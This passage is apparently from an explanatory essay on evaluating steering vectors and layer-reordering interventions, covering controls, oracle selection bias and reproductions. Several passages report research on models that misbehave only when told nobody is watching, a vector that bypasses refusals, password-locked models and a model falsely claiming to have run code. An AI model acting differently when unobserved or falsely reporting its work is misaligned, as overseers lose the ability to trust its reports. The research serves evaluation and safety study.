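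The results were less consistent for a smaller model, Gemma-2-2B-it. The best of 24 vectors succeeded on 96.9% of the requests, but only three exceeded 70%. The 96.9% is also somewhat inflated, because the best vector was picked by its score on the test itself. The Llama result is more reliable, because the researchers chose the vector and its strength using a small, separate set of prompts.

### A vector that learned to say "To"

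*Small Vectors, Big Effects* trained its vectors with much more information, starting each one at zero. The model attempted every maths problem 16 times, a program checked the answers, and training made the better-than-average attempts more likely. If 4 of the 16 attempts were correct, the average score was 0.25, so each correct attempt counted for +0.75 and each wrong one for −0.25.

One training step used 128 problems, which makes 2,048 scored attempts. If each score is only "right" or "wrong", a single step could convey up to 2,048 bits, slightly more than the 2,000 bits in an answer key to 1,000 four-choice questions. So the vectors did receive information about mathematics problems. But the researchers tested them on six benchmarks other than the training set, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain the results unless the datasets overlap.

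To find out where the gains came from, the researchers trained a vector at one layer at a time. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector at the last layer closed more than half of the gap between the original model and the fully trained one. This is surprising because no layer comes after it to do more mathematics. A vector added there can only make some next tokens more likely and others less likely.

The vector favoured the token "To" most, and most of its effect was on the first word of the answer. When the researchers added "To" to the end of each prompt for the unmodified model, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. Right answers in *COMPASS* also often began with "To".

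Since the word "To" contains no mathematics, most of the last-layer gain must have come from something Qwen could already do, and a user could have obtained it by typing that word. The control therefore supports both the text claim and the network claim, though it provides less evidence about the remaining quarter of the gain.

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the last-layer vector closed only a modest part of the gap, and the word it favoured was "Step". Adding "Step" to the prompt also helped the unmodified model. When the model always picked its highest-scoring token, adding the word worked better than the vector, perhaps because a prefix is added once while the vector affects every later token. Training on a second dataset led to the same two words.

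A vector one layer earlier did better than the last-layer vector, and its effect was harder to imitate with text. In Qwen, it also made the model more likely to write "To". In addition, it made the model more likely to begin a comment in Python code and to write "calculations" instead of "solution", which may have delayed a premature ending. More than half of this vector's gain remained when the researchers inserted it after the attention step, the part of the layer that moves information between tokens. These changes in the model's writing look more like working habits than new mathematical ability, but they happen throughout the answer, so a prefix can't test them all.

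A prefix can also fail to match a vector's effect. In the Llama refusal experiment, starting each reply with "Here's a step-by-step" gave a success rate of 30.0%, compared with 93.1% for the vector. The vector did more than produce a compliant opening, but the experiment tried only one opening, and another might have come closer to the vector's rate.

### Controls and what they exclude

Researchers faced a version of this problem earlier with probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's activations. A probe might succeed because the activations already encode the property or because the probe learned it during training. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed checking this with "control tasks". They gave each word a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. The random labels weren't in the model,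 so a probe could do well only by memorising them. A convincing probe does much better on the real task than on the control.

An evaluator can adapt this idea to interventions, along with three other controls.

| Control | If only the real intervention works, this excludes | Still possible |
|---|---|---|
| A random direction of equal size | Any push of that size would raise the score | The vector taught a skill |
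| A vector fitted to shuffled labels | The gain came only from format or subject matter | The correct labels taught a skill |
| Held-out questions from another dataset, with and without the vector | Memorised answers, or quirks of one dataset | The vector taught a general skill |
| The same fitting on a model known to lack the ability | The fitting can supply the ability by itself | The models differ in some other way |

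The random-direction control is easy to run but weak. In a space of 3,584 dimensions, a random vector typically has only about 1/√3,584, or 1.7%, of its length along any particular direction, so it will disturb the model without pushing it much towards anything. The evaluator should also try the random vector at the same layers and strengths as the real one. Suppose steering only changes which questions a model gets right, leaving it with a 50% chance on each. If she tries 50 combinations of layer and strength on 100 questions and the results are independent, the best will typically score about 61%. A random vector tried at only one setting would typically score about 50%, so comparing the two would make a useless method look good.

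Shuffled labels need similar care when the vector is a difference between averages. Take the earlier example with set A at (5, 1) and (3, 3) and set B at (1, −1) and (1, −3). The difference between their averages is (3, 4), with length 5. If shuffling swaps (3, 3) with (1, −1), the averages become (3, 0) and (2, 0), and the difference is (1, 0), with length 1. The evaluator has to scale it up to length 5, or she will be comparing a strong intervention with a weak one.

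An evaluator can score a vector fitted to shuffled answers in two ways. Scoring it against the same shuffled answers, as Hewitt and Liang did with probes, measures how much it can memorise. Scoring it against the correct answers to new questions measures how much of the gain doesn't depend on correct labels. If the shuffled vector does as well on this second test as the one fitted to correct answers, the latter isn't a direction for correctness, but its labels didn't supply the ability either. That result can therefore be good evidence that the ability comes from the model.

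For a vector that should control a choice between two behaviours, the evaluator can also test the effect of reversing its sign. The single-example experiments included a model trained to choose harmful actions only when a prompt implied that nobody was watching. Adding the best vector made the model choose the harmful action on 93.4% of prompts where it normally behaved well. Subtracting the vector made it behave well on 83.4% of prompts where it normally didn't. An earlier vector, which the model's developers made from differences between activations, caused harmful choices whether they added or subtracted it, so it was disrupting the model's good behaviour rather than controlling the choice.

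The most informative control is a model that lacks the ability, but the evaluator can't test it with a vector fitted to the original model. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, vectors trained on Qwen2.5-Math-7B made the closely related Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct worse. On a scale where 0 is performance without vectors and 1 is performance with the model's own vectors, they scored −0.34. The Instruct model can still do mathematics, since its own vectors improved its performance. A vector may fail in another model because the two models use different directions, so the evaluator has to repeat the whole fitting procedure on the control model.

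Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) made this check with fine-tuning in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. They built five pairs of models. One model in each pair misbehaved only when told that nobody would review its replies. Ten kinds of text attack produced the bad behaviour about equally often in both models of a pair. The researchers then trained a random 5% of the weights on open examples of the behaviour. Afterwards, in all five pairs, the model with the hidden behaviour showed it more than its partner did.

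Where no control model is available, Kane and colleagues compare different behaviours in one model. An earlier search had found prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B falsely claim to have run code, but none that made it lash out at the user or recommend hard drugs. They attached an adapter, a small set of extra weights that fine-tuning changes instead of the model's own, and trained 5% of it on each behaviour. They then divided each resulting score by the score from training the whole adapter. The ratio was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for each of the other two behaviours.

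Training too many weights made the difference disappear, because the model could then learn any of the behaviours, while training too few taught it nothing. An intervention can only distinguish elicitation from teaching if it is too weak to teach the behaviour, and the evaluator needs a control to check that it is. Most of the five hidden behaviours stood out best with 3–10% of the weights trained, but one, leaving a task unfinished, needed 10–50%.

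All these models could probably have produced the behaviours if asked, so the experiments test whether steering can distinguish models that already have a tendency from those that don't. The results might differ for abilities. Models with a deliberately hidden ability, such as those in *The Elicitation Game*, provide the opposite control. Steering those models failed on multiple-choice questions where prompting worked, so a vector's failure to elicit an ability is poor evidence that the model lacks it.

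### Whether steering is a kind of training

Many people think that steering reveals abilities and fine-tuning creates them. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* proposes that there is an "elicitation overhang", meaning abilities that models have but that nobody yet knows how to bring out. Prompts can reduce this overhang. For example, asking a model to reason step by step often improves its answers, and the researchers say that such interventions "do not supply the LLM with extra task-relevant information". They make this claim only about prompts, not about steering vectors. They suspect that steering can elicit more than prompts can, but doubt that steering can teach a new skill.

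In one thought experiment, a model has learned to imitate eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians. It has never seen eloquent mathematics, so it may not write any in response to any prompt. Adding a vector to its activations might activate the machinery for eloquence and mathematics at once. That would elicit a combination that never appeared in the training data, although it is debatable whether the model already had the combined ability or only its two parts.

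On another view, steering is just a way to train a model from a small number of examples. It may need fewer than ordinary fine-tuning, partly because it uses contrasting pairs, which cancel out whatever the two prompts have in common. But fine-tuning could use contrasting pairs too. If this view is right, steering's advantage should shrink as the number of examples grows, and a vector should add little to a model already trained thoroughly on good demonstrations and on the score itself. A large extra gain in such a model would suggest that steering does something that training does not.

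The two views seem to fit different vectors. The researchers made the "Love" minus "Hate" vector from two words, without using correct answers or optimising the vector itself, so it contains almost no information about any task beyond what they learned while choosing the layer and strength. The maths vectors came from thousands of scored attempts and the same sort of optimisation that trains a whole network. It would be strange not to call this training just because the result is a vector. The single-example vectors were also trained, but on so little data that the model must have contributed nearly everything.

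Training a vector doesn't necessarily teach the model anything. Greenblatt and colleagues trained password-locked models when they fine-tuned them on a single demonstration, but this was almost certainly elicitation. The claim that steering can't teach a model also needs evidence, because a vector of thousands of trained numbers could apparently hold a modest skill. An evaluator who fits a vector to data should therefore also fine-tune the model on the same examples, and try both methods on a second model that lacks the ability. If both methods work on the first model and neither works on the second, the ability was probably already in the first model.

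## Tracing what the intervention was told

Two evaluators can add the same vectors to the same model and get very different scores because one of them used the correct answers to choose the layers. Even a vector that contains no useful information can raise a score if the evaluator uses the answers to decide where, when or how strongly to add it. So the evaluator has to trace the information behind these choices as well as the information in the vector.

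### Five sources of information

She can do this by listing every choice behind a result (the vector, the layers, the strength, the tokens, the stopping point) and noting what determined it. Each answer usually falls into one of five grades.

| What settled the choice | Example | The most it can pass on about a scored question |
|---|---|---|
| The answer to that question | Try many layers on each question and keep whichever gives the right answer | Often the whole answer |
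| The answers to the whole test set | Try many layers, keep the one with the best test score, and use it throughout | A fraction of a bit per question |
| A stronger model running alongside | Steer whenever the stronger model would have written something else | Whatever the stronger model has worked out |
| Labels on separate questions | Pick a layer on practice questions, or train a predictor on them | Nothing specific to that question, but perhaps a general method |
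| No labels | Pick a layer from the geometry of the activations | Nothing |

An evaluator should grade the whole result by the choice that used the most information. If she builds a vector from practice questions but uses the answer key to set its strength on each test question, the result is an oracle result.

"No labels" often describes only one of the choices made in setting up an intervention. *TopoSteer* (2026) picks layers with a geometric calculation on activations already collected for building the steering vectors, so it needs no trial runs on held-out questions. But someone still had to sort the example prompts into two sets to build those vectors, and to set the steering strength and the number of layers.

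At the opposite extreme, *Where to Steer* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2026) computes an "oracle steering vector" for each question. This vector is the model's activations when the right answer follows the question minus its activations when the wrong answer does. It is made from the right answer, so it would be no surprise if adding it made that answer more likely. Gadgil and colleagues use these vectors to help choose a layer and don't present them as something a user could deploy.

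### Choosing with the answer key

Suppose an evaluator tries K interventions on a question and keeps the best. Write c<sub>k</sub> = 1 if intervention k gives the right answer and c<sub>k</sub> = 0 if it doesn't. *FinExam-10K* (2026), a work on financial reasoning, defines the oracle's score on a question in this way:

c<sub>oracle</sub> = max(c<sub>1</sub>, …, c<sub>K</sub>)

Picking the best of K interventions with the answer key gives a score of 1 whenever at least one of the K attempts is right. This is the same as pass@K with a perfect checker, so if the attempts are independent, the pass@K formula gives the expected score.

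If an evaluator tries 50 independent disturbances on each question, and each has a 10% chance of producing the right answer, at least one will succeed on 1 − 0.9<sup>50</sup> = 99.5% of questions. Any one of them used on every question would score only 10%. The other 89.5 points come from using the answer key to pick a disturbance that worked for each question.

Real interventions overlap in their effects, so an evaluator can't use the formula to correct a published score. Fifty copies of the same vector, for example, would score only 10%. The evaluator can instead measure how much selection inflates the score by choosing the intervention on one version of a question and scoring it on another, such as one with the answer options in a different order. If the 50 disturbances succeed at random each time, the one chosen on the first version will succeed on the second only 10% of the time.

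Štefánik, Kadlčík and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Routing as a New Dimension for Test-time Versatility of LLMs*, ran a check of this kind on models with reordered layers. Two thirds of the layer orders that their search had identified as valid for a set of visual puzzles failed when the options appeared in a different order. They call an oracle over many such layer orders a "multiple-comparisons trap", and propose a "transferable oracle" that counts an intervention only if it gives the right answer in two independent draws.

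Requiring two successes helps most when the list of candidates is short. Each useless disturbance now passes with probability 0.1² = 0.01, so at least one of 50 still passes on 1 − 0.99<sup>50</sup> = 39.5% of questions, while at least one of three passes on 3.0%. The rule also undercounts good interventions, because one that works 80% of the time passes both draws only 64% of the time.

As with the random-direction control, a fair baseline needs as many tries as the intervention, even when nobody consults an answer key. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) makes this point about its own method, which tests several steering strengths and keeps the smallest one that meets its acceptance criteria. Repeated samples from the unchanged model could also serve as the baseline.

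### How many bits a choice can pass

Picking one option out of N can pass on at most log<sub>2</sub> N bits. A model with 32 layers has

32 × 31 × 30 / 6 = 4,960

different sets of three layers, and log<sub>2</sub> 4,960 is about 12.3. A yes/no answer needs 1 bit, a four-choice answer needs 2, and a whole number below 1,000 needs about 10. An evaluator who picks a set of three layers for each question can therefore pass on any of these answers in full.

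She can do this unintentionally. Suppose half of the 4,960 sets push the model towards "yes" and the other half towards "no", regardless of the question. Keeping a set that produces the right answer to a question then amounts to giving the model that answer, and a model that was never given the question would score 100%.

If she has to use one set for the whole test, her choice still passes on at most 12.3 bits, but they are spread over every question, an average of at most 0.12 bits each on a 100-question test. Suppose all 4,960 sets produce random, independent yes/no answers. Their true accuracy is 50%, but the best set will typically score about 68% on a test of 100 questions and about 89% on a test of 20. So tuning on the test set does much less harm than choosing a set separately for each question, provided the test is large.

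These figures are upper limits on how much information a choice could have passed on, and the actual amount may be smaller. For example, if no set of layers makes the model say "yes" to a given question, using the answer key to choose layers can't help with that question. Measuring how much of the capacity matters requires an experiment.

### One test, five ways of choosing

*Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* reports such an experiment. The researchers steered Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Aya-Expanse-8B towards six persona traits. Each test item is a statement that the model accepts or rejects, and the "right" answer is the one that fits the trait. For conscientiousness, the right answers include "yes" to "It is important to be organized and tidy" and "no" to "I am flighty and irresponsible".

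For each trait and model, they used 700 statements to build a vector at every layer, 200 to train the deployable method and 100 for the test. They measured how much steering raised the probability of the fitting answer, counting only "yes" and "no". The main comparison leaves out statements where the unsteered model already gave the fitting answer a probability of 99% or more, since steering can hardly improve those. This removed 42% of the test statements for Llama and 80% for Aya.

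The table gives the gain from steering three layers, in percentage points, averaged here over the six traits.

| How the researchers chose the three layers | Llama | Aya |
|---|---|---|
| Best of all 4,960 sets for each statement, using its answer | 32.5 | 21.7 |
| Three best single layers for each statement, using its answer | 31.4 | 18.3 |
| One set for the whole test, using the test answers | 24.1 | 14.6 |
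| A predictor trained on separate statements | 30.3 | 15.1 |
| One set for the whole test, using scores from building the vectors | 20.1 | 0.6 |

The full search needs 4,960 trials per statement. Measuring each layer alone and taking the best three needs only 32, and did nearly as well. The vectors at neighbouring middle layers point in similar directions, so one layer can often stand in for another. A third layer was also often unnecessary. The full search included one of the bottom three layers, where adding the vector has almost no effect, in a third of its choices for Llama and 61% for Aya. So far fewer than 4,960 of the choices differed meaningfully.

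The researchers chose the fixed set in the third row by averaging each layer's effect over the test statements and taking the best three. Although this used the test answers, the fixed set did worse on average than the predictor, which didn't use them. A fixed set uses the same layers for every statement, and some statements respond badly to it. With five layers, the fixed set corrected 228 wrong answers across the full test and made 249 right ones wrong. The full search, which stopped at three layers, made no right answers wrong, but this doesn't show that the steering was gentle, because the search had the answer key and could always choose layers that had no effect.

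### Removing the answer key

The deployable method replaces the answer key with three components that learn from the 200 separate statements or follow preset rules.

A ranker chooses which layers to steer. A separate language model turns the statement into an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers that represents its meaning, and a standard compression method reduces the list to 25 numbers. A small neural network then predicts how much steering each of the 32 layers would help. The researchers trained this network on trials in which they steered each layer alone on the training statements and used the answers to measure the effect.

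A direction classifier uses the same 25 numbers to predict whether the fitting answer is "yes" or "no". A stopping rule then adds the ranked layers one at a time and checks after each whether the model has moved towards the predicted answer. It stops when another layer barely helps, or when the combined probability of "yes" and "no" falls too low. It adds at most five layers, or three if the unsteered model gives the predicted answer less than a 50% chance.

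With the number of layers fixed at three, the ranker recovered an average of 93% of the oracle's gain on Llama and 65% on Aya. Aya's results ranged from 92% on the desire to create allies to 23% on cognitive enhancement (2.5 of a possible 10.9 points). Some are based on very few statements, in one case only eight.

The stopping rule mainly limits damage. The researchers asked the steered models to explain their answers and measured how poorly another model predicted the text, since garbled text tends to be hard to predict. On Llama, the stopping rule reduced the average rise in this measure from 9.4 to 5.6 while keeping essentially all of the overall gain.

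For each new statement, the method needs one pass through the embedding model, one unsteered pass and at most five short steered passes. It used an average of 2.6 layers on Llama and 1.8 on Aya. Preparation takes more compute, because trying 32 layers on 200 statements requires 6,400 steered passes for each trait and model, plus building the vectors. A developer or someone with open weights could run this much computation on models of this size, but would also need labelled statements of the right kind. The researchers didn't test whether the predictors work on traits they weren't trained on.

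### Borrowing another statement's layers

A search over 4,960 sets of layers might find a good one by luck, so the researchers also steered each statement with layers that the oracle had chosen for a different statement. They swapped layers only between statements with the same fitting answer and repeated the shuffle 1,000 times. A statement's own layers did better than the swapped ones for all twelve combinations of trait and model.

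The researchers conclude that the best layers depend on the individual statement, but lucky choices would produce the same pattern. In the example of 50 useless disturbances, the one chosen for a question is right 99.5% of the time, while one borrowed from another question is right 10% of the time. The size of the gain that remains with borrowed layers is better evidence. On Llama, borrowed layers gave an average gain of 29.0 points, compared with 32.5 for a statement's own layers. On Aya, they gave 14.9 compared with 21.7. Most of the oracle's gain therefore doesn't depend on choosing layers for the exact statement. The rest could reflect something real about each statement or a quirk of its wording. Choosing layers on one wording and scoring them on another would help to distinguish these, but the study used a single prompt template for each model.

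Borrowing from a statement with the opposite fitting answer had a much larger effect. For the trait of wanting to maximise one's impact on the world, it cut the average gain on Llama from 30.0 points to 13.0. Much of the benefit therefore came from information about whether the fitting answer was "yes" or "no", which is the complete answer on a yes/no test.

The deployable method also needs a source for this bit. Its direction classifier correctly predicted the fitting answer for 96.6% of the test statements, using only 25 numbers from the embedding model and nothing from Llama or Aya. The unsteered Llama gave the fitting answer an average probability of about 78%, so someone who only wanted fitting answers could ignore Llama and use the classifier's predictions. The classifier guides only the stopping rule, but the ranker takes the same 25 numbers as input and could get the same information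 from them.

The method is still useful to a developer who wants a model to express a trait more consistently, and the result is good evidence that someone with the weights can shift these answers easily. It is much weaker evidence of what the network could already do. It also measures persona answers, not problem-solving. A classifier can learn from 200 examples to recognise which statements sound conscientious, but it presumably couldn't learn the answers to unseen mathematics problems that way. A method that recovers 93% of an oracle's gain on persona statements might therefore recover far less on mathematics problems.

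### A second model that decides when to steer

In other experiments, the information comes from a more capable model that runs alongside the one being steered. Developers train "thinking" models to work through a problem at length before answering. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2026) examines what this training adds to the base model, the version from before the training.

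The researchers first had each thinking model write out solutions. They then sorted the sentences into 5 to 15 categories, such as "Problem Decomposition" and "Performing Calculations", using a sparse autoencoder, a small network that finds a limited number of recurring patterns in activations. For each category, they trained a steering vector for the base model. They used places where the two models would write different next tokens, and trained the vector to make the thinking model's token more likely.

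They then combined the two models into a hybrid, which writes an answer one token at a time:

1. Both models predict the next token from the text so far.
2. If they agree, the hybrid writes that token.
3. If they disagree, the autoencoder reads the thinking model's activations and picks a category.
4. The base model receives the vector for that category and writes the token.

The thinking model has to run throughout, because its predictions determine when to steer and its activations determine which vector to use. Since the two models in a pair are about the same size, the hybrid needs roughly twice the computation per token of the thinking model alone. Anyone who can run the hybrid can also run the thinking model alone, which usually gives better answers. Venhoff and colleagues use the hybrid to investigate what training teaches, and for that purpose the extra computation doesn't matter.

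They tested nine pairs on three sets of mathematics problems and measured what share of the gap between the base and thinking models the hybrid recovered. The hybrid recovered an average of about 76% for the four thinking models trained by reinforcement learning and about 11% for the four distilled models, which had learned by imitating a stronger model's solutions. For QwQ-32B, which had both kinds of training, it recovered about 20%.

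Three of the pairs share a base model, Qwen2.5-32B, which makes them easier to compare. These are their accuracies on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| Thinking model | Training | Base model | Hybrid | Thinking model alone | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Imitation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
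| QwQ-32B | Both | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% |

On GSM8K, a set of easier word problems, the shares were 94%, 32% and 29%. Venhoff and colleagues infer that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use skills its base model already has, while imitation also teaches new skills. They acknowledge that the low recovery for distilled models might instead mean their method failed to find good vectors.

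Part of the gap may also come from the prompts. Venhoff and colleagues told the thinking models to reason step by step, while they gave the base model and the hybrid only the question and an instruction to answer it. They did this so that any reasoning in the hybrid would come from the vectors, but a better prompt might have closed some of the gap without steering.

### What the thinking model passes on

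Venhoff and colleagues argue that the steering can't be dictating correct answers, because it uses a handful of vectors on a small share of the tokens, around 5–12% for the models trained by reinforcement learning. A rough calculation suggests that this argument isn't enough by itself. In a 500-token answer with 60 steered tokens and 15 possible vectors, each choice of vector can carry log<sub>2</sub> 15 = 3.9 bits, or 234 bits in total. The choice of which tokens to steer can carry about another 265 bits. Together that is roughly 500 bits, while the final answer to a problem may need only 10.

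The hybrid is very unlikely to use this capacity as a secret code, since nobody trained it to. But the thinking model can help more simply, by determining when the hybrid steers. Suppose the base model is about to write "16" in a calculation where the right number is 17, and the thinking model predicts "17". Because the models disagree, the hybrid steers at that token, with a vector trained to favour what thinking models write. Even if the vector only encourages careful calculation, the base model gets help just as it is about to make a mistake. The hybrid may therefore do well on a test that the base model could not pass alone.

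The control experiments show how much the hybrid depends on this help. Venhoff and colleagues ran them on two of the pairs trained by reinforcement learning, one with 1.5 billion weights and one with 32 billion. The complete hybrid recovered about 77% of the gap in both pairs.

| Change to the hybrid | Share of gap recovered, small pair and large pair |
|---|---|
| None | About 77% for both |
| Right moments, randomly chosen category | 20–28% |
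| Right moments and categories, random directions of equal size | −28% and −13% |
| Random moments | −8% and 28% |

Random directions made the base model worse, so its improvement depended on the trained vectors, not just on being disturbed at the right moments. This supports the claim that the base model can carry out these reasoning steps when something pushes it to. But most of the improvement disappeared when either the moment or the category was random, and in the full hybrid both come from the thinking model. Choosing the next step is a large part of solving a math problem, so the 76% isn't the share of the thinking model's ability that the base model has on its own.

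An evaluator could test this by removing the thinking model, much as the persona experiments removed the answer key. She would train a small classifier on separate problems to decide, from the base model's activations alone, when and how to steer. If this version still recovered most of the gap, the base model's activations would contain enough information to guide the steering. She would then need the controls for trained interventions, because the classifier might have learned part of the skill.

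Venhoff and colleagues kept the test answers out of their other choices. They trained three sets of vectors for each pair and picked the best set using 788 separate questions. The result still belongs in the grade for a stronger model running alongside, because running that model is the best-informed choice in the procedure.

### What an oracle result is good for

An oracle result can set an upper limit on a family of interventions. In the persona experiments, the unsteered models strongly preferred the wrong answer on 206 statements. For 155 of these, no selection method changed the answer, not even a search through all 4,960 sets of layers using the answer key. A predictor without the key can't do better than that search if it uses the same vectors, strengths and number of layers, so an evaluator needn't build one for those statements.

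The limit doesn't apply to the model, because another vector, a different strength or a good prompt might still work. *When and How Much to Imagine* (2026) makes this distinction for a system that answers questions about physical space, sometimes after generating imagined views. The system scored 77.3% on its own, 88.0% when the researchers used the true answers to decide when it should imagine, and 95.3% when they also used them to choose among the imagined sequences. They call the increases "conditional headroom" because both depend on the candidates the system had already produced.

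An oracle's choices can also serve as training data. The ranker in the persona experiments learned from trials scored with the answers, then worked without them. How well this works varies a lot. Gadgil and colleagues measured how steeply a model's preference for a trait's answer rises with steering strength. Compared with using a fixed layer, choosing the best single layer for each input with the answer key improved this slope by an average of 55% on one model and 86% on another. Their learned predictor improved it by about 19% and 12%. Štefánik and colleagues chose among a model's ordinary answer, its answer with reordered layers and its answer after written reasoning. The oracle scored 81.6% on average and the best usable rule 71.2%, a difference they call the "price of selection".

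A high oracle score can be a reason to look further if it is well above what the same search would achieve with useless interventions. Suppose an evaluator tries 50 steering vectors on problems that a model always fails, and for 90% of the problems she can use the answer key to pick out a vector that works. If 50 random vectors of equal size also reach 90%, she has learned only that 50 tries are enough to get that score by chance. If they reach 20%, the steering vectors probably have a real effect, and it is worth training a predictor or searching for a prompt that does the same. Until one of those works on new problems, she should report the 90% as an oracle result, along with the number of interventions she tried.

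## A worked case: running a model's layers in a different order

Two groups of researchers have taken one oracle result from its first striking score to a test of something a user could run. In *Skip a Layer or Loop it?* (2025), Ziyue Li, Yang Li and Tianyi Zhou searched for a good order of layers for each question separately. In a 2026 paper with the same main title, presented at the machine learning conference ICML, they repeated the search on other models and added a small network meant to replace it. In September 2026, Justus Westerhoff, Stephan Olbrich and colleagues reported a reproduction on six models in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*. They confirmed that the search finds many orders that correct wrong answers, but did not confirm that the network can choose among them.

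### Searching with the answer key

The search starts from the normal order and edits it. One edit skips or repeats a block of up to four neighbouring layers. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers and therefore 138 such blocks, which gives 276 possible first edits and tens of thousands of pairs of edits. To decide which to try, Li and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play Go. Each order of layers (a "program") is a node in a tree, and its children are programs with one more edit. The search runs the model with a program and records a reward of 1 if the output matches the correct answer and 0 if it doesn't. When it chooses which existing program to build on, it prefers the one with the highest value of

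R/v + c√(ln V / v) − λL/D

R is the total reward from a program and those built on it, v is the number of times the search has visited it, V is the number of trials so far, L is the number of layers the program runs, and D is the number of layers in the model. The first term favours programs that have led to correct answers, the second favours programs the search has rarely tried, and the third penalises length. With λ = 5, the setting in the 2025 work, each additional layer in a 36-layer model lowers the score by 5/36, or about 0.14, so a program that runs one more layer than another needs a success rate 14 percentage points higher to get the same score.

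The correct answer is therefore used both to guide the search and to select the final program. On the hardest of five levels of DART-Math, a collection of mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-3B scores 1.3% with its layers in the normal order. The search finds a working program for 11.6% of the questions if it can only skip layers, 16.9% if it can only repeat them, and 41.8% if it can do both.

The 2025 results are a reason to be careful with scores like these. Li and colleagues ran the search for six models on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions. With the layers in their normal order, the weakest model scored 24.8%, about what guessing would give with four options, and the strongest scored 76.0%. With the search, all six scored 95.8%. That score is very little evidence about any one model, because it is the same for a model that is guessing and a model that knows most of the answers.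 Mathematics answers are harder to guess, and the search scores there vary with the model and the difficulty, so the 41.8% may contain more information, though the score alone doesn't show how much.

### A router to replace the search

Li and colleagues consider the search to need too much computation for practical use, so they train a router, a network of about 2.1 million weights that takes a question as input and proposes a program. A separate language model first turns the question into vectors. For each layer, the router then predicts whether a new block starts there and whether the model should skip, keep or repeat that block. Combining these predictions gives a ranked list of programs, and the model runs the first one. They train the router on every working program the search found for the training questions, without using the answers to the test questions. In the earlier grading of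 information, the method therefore moves from the top row (the answer to the question itself) down to labels on separate questions.

Choosing a program takes 0.8% as long as one ordinary pass through the model used for timing. Many of the chosen programs skip layers, so total running time fell slightly.

The reported gains are much smaller than the search's, but the router's first choice beat the normal order for all four models at all five levels. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 30.6% to 42.7% at the second level, and Qwen2.5-3B's rose from 17.7% to 46.1% at the easiest. On the hardest level, where the search had reached 41.8%, the router raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy from 1.5% to 7.1% on the test questions. If these figures held up, they would show that someone with the weights can get the model to solve more math problems with almost no extra computation.

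### Repairing the answer format

All of these scores depend on how the models were asked. The prompt told the model to give only the final answer, inside a typesetting command that draws a box, and included an example box containing the word ANSWER. The model's reply could be at most 50 tokens long, and the scoring program read only what was in the box.

Westerhoff and colleagues ran the unmodified models with this prompt on 10,000 questions. In 43.8% of its replies, Qwen3-8B copied the box with the word ANSWER still inside. Qwen2.5-3B usually began to reason in prose and ran out of tokens, so 99.5% of its replies contained no box. Both kinds of reply count as wrong, even if the model could have solved the problem. They then put one solved example, "What is 1+1?" followed by a boxed 2, before each question. In the normal layer order, this raised Qwen3-8B's score from 22.1% to 33.7% and Qwen2.5-3B's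 from 0.1% to 22.6%.

They also repeated the original experiment as closely as they could, using the released search code, the original prompt and a reconstruction of the original questions. They ran each search three times with different random seeds. Alongside the router, they tested a much simpler method, which was to choose a single fixed program on separate questions and use it for every test question. The table gives the results for the easiest level, with the range over the three searches.

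| Method | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Normal order, original prompt | 0.9% | 42.8% |
| Router's first choice, original prompt | 2.0–8.3% | 35.9–44.4% |
| One fixed program, original prompt | 35.2–43.9% | 49.5–52.2% |
| Normal order, prompt with the solved example | 54.2% | 65.8% |

The fixed program did better than the router wherever the router gained anything, and a line of text did better than both. The router and the fixed program improved accuracy only on questions where the unmodified model had given an unusable reply. With the solved example added to the prompt, neither method helped any of the four models tested this way.

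Format repair is elicitation in a thin sense, like getting GPT2-Medium to write "Warsaw" as its next word. The model could already do some of the sums, and the new layer order got it to put the results where the scoring program read them. Anyone could have done better by typing an example into the prompt, without access to the weights. But an evaluator who saw Qwen2.5-3B go from 0.9% to 43.9% might well mistake this for a hidden ability, and report that reordering had unlocked mathematical reasoning that only people with the weights could reach. These gains don't support Li and colleagues' conclusion that the normal order captures "only a narrow subset" of a model's latent reasoning.

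A better prompt also raises the baseline for the headline result. On the hardest level's test questions, Qwen2.5-3B scores 15.2% with its layers in the normal order when the prompt includes the solved example. This is about ten times the reported baseline and twice the router's reported score, but still well below the search's 41.8%.

The reproduction doesn't explain why Li and colleagues also report router gains for LLaMA-3.2-3B and Qwen1.5-MoE, the other two models in the original study, which rarely make these formatting mistakes. Westerhoff and colleagues couldn't reproduce those gains, and they acknowledge that their reconstruction of the questions may not match the original exactly. They also found that the router's gain on Qwen2.5-3B at the second level ranged from 0.7 to 13.5 points depending only on the random seed of the search that produced its training data.

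### When there is nothing to repair

For their main experiments, Westerhoff and colleagues kept the solved example in the prompt and wrote their own version of the search, which tries more alternatives for each question. It did as well as before. Across six models and five levels, the share of questions for which the search found a working program was 31 to 68 percentage points higher than the share answered with the layers in their normal order, so there is little dispute that such programs exist.

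However, the router's first choice was the normal layer order for every test question. Across all 90 combinations of six models, five levels and three searches, the router scored exactly the same as the unmodified model.

This happened because the router learns a separate best guess for each layer. Suppose the search finds ten working programs for a question, and each one skips or repeats a different layer. For any single layer, nine of the ten programs keep it unchanged, so the best guess is "keep". Together, these guesses give the normal order, even though none of the ten programs uses it. In the real training data, the normal order made up only 2–7% of the examples, but "keep" made up 80–90% of the labels. The original search concentrated on a few edits, so the router's combined guesses there often gave one of those edits instead.

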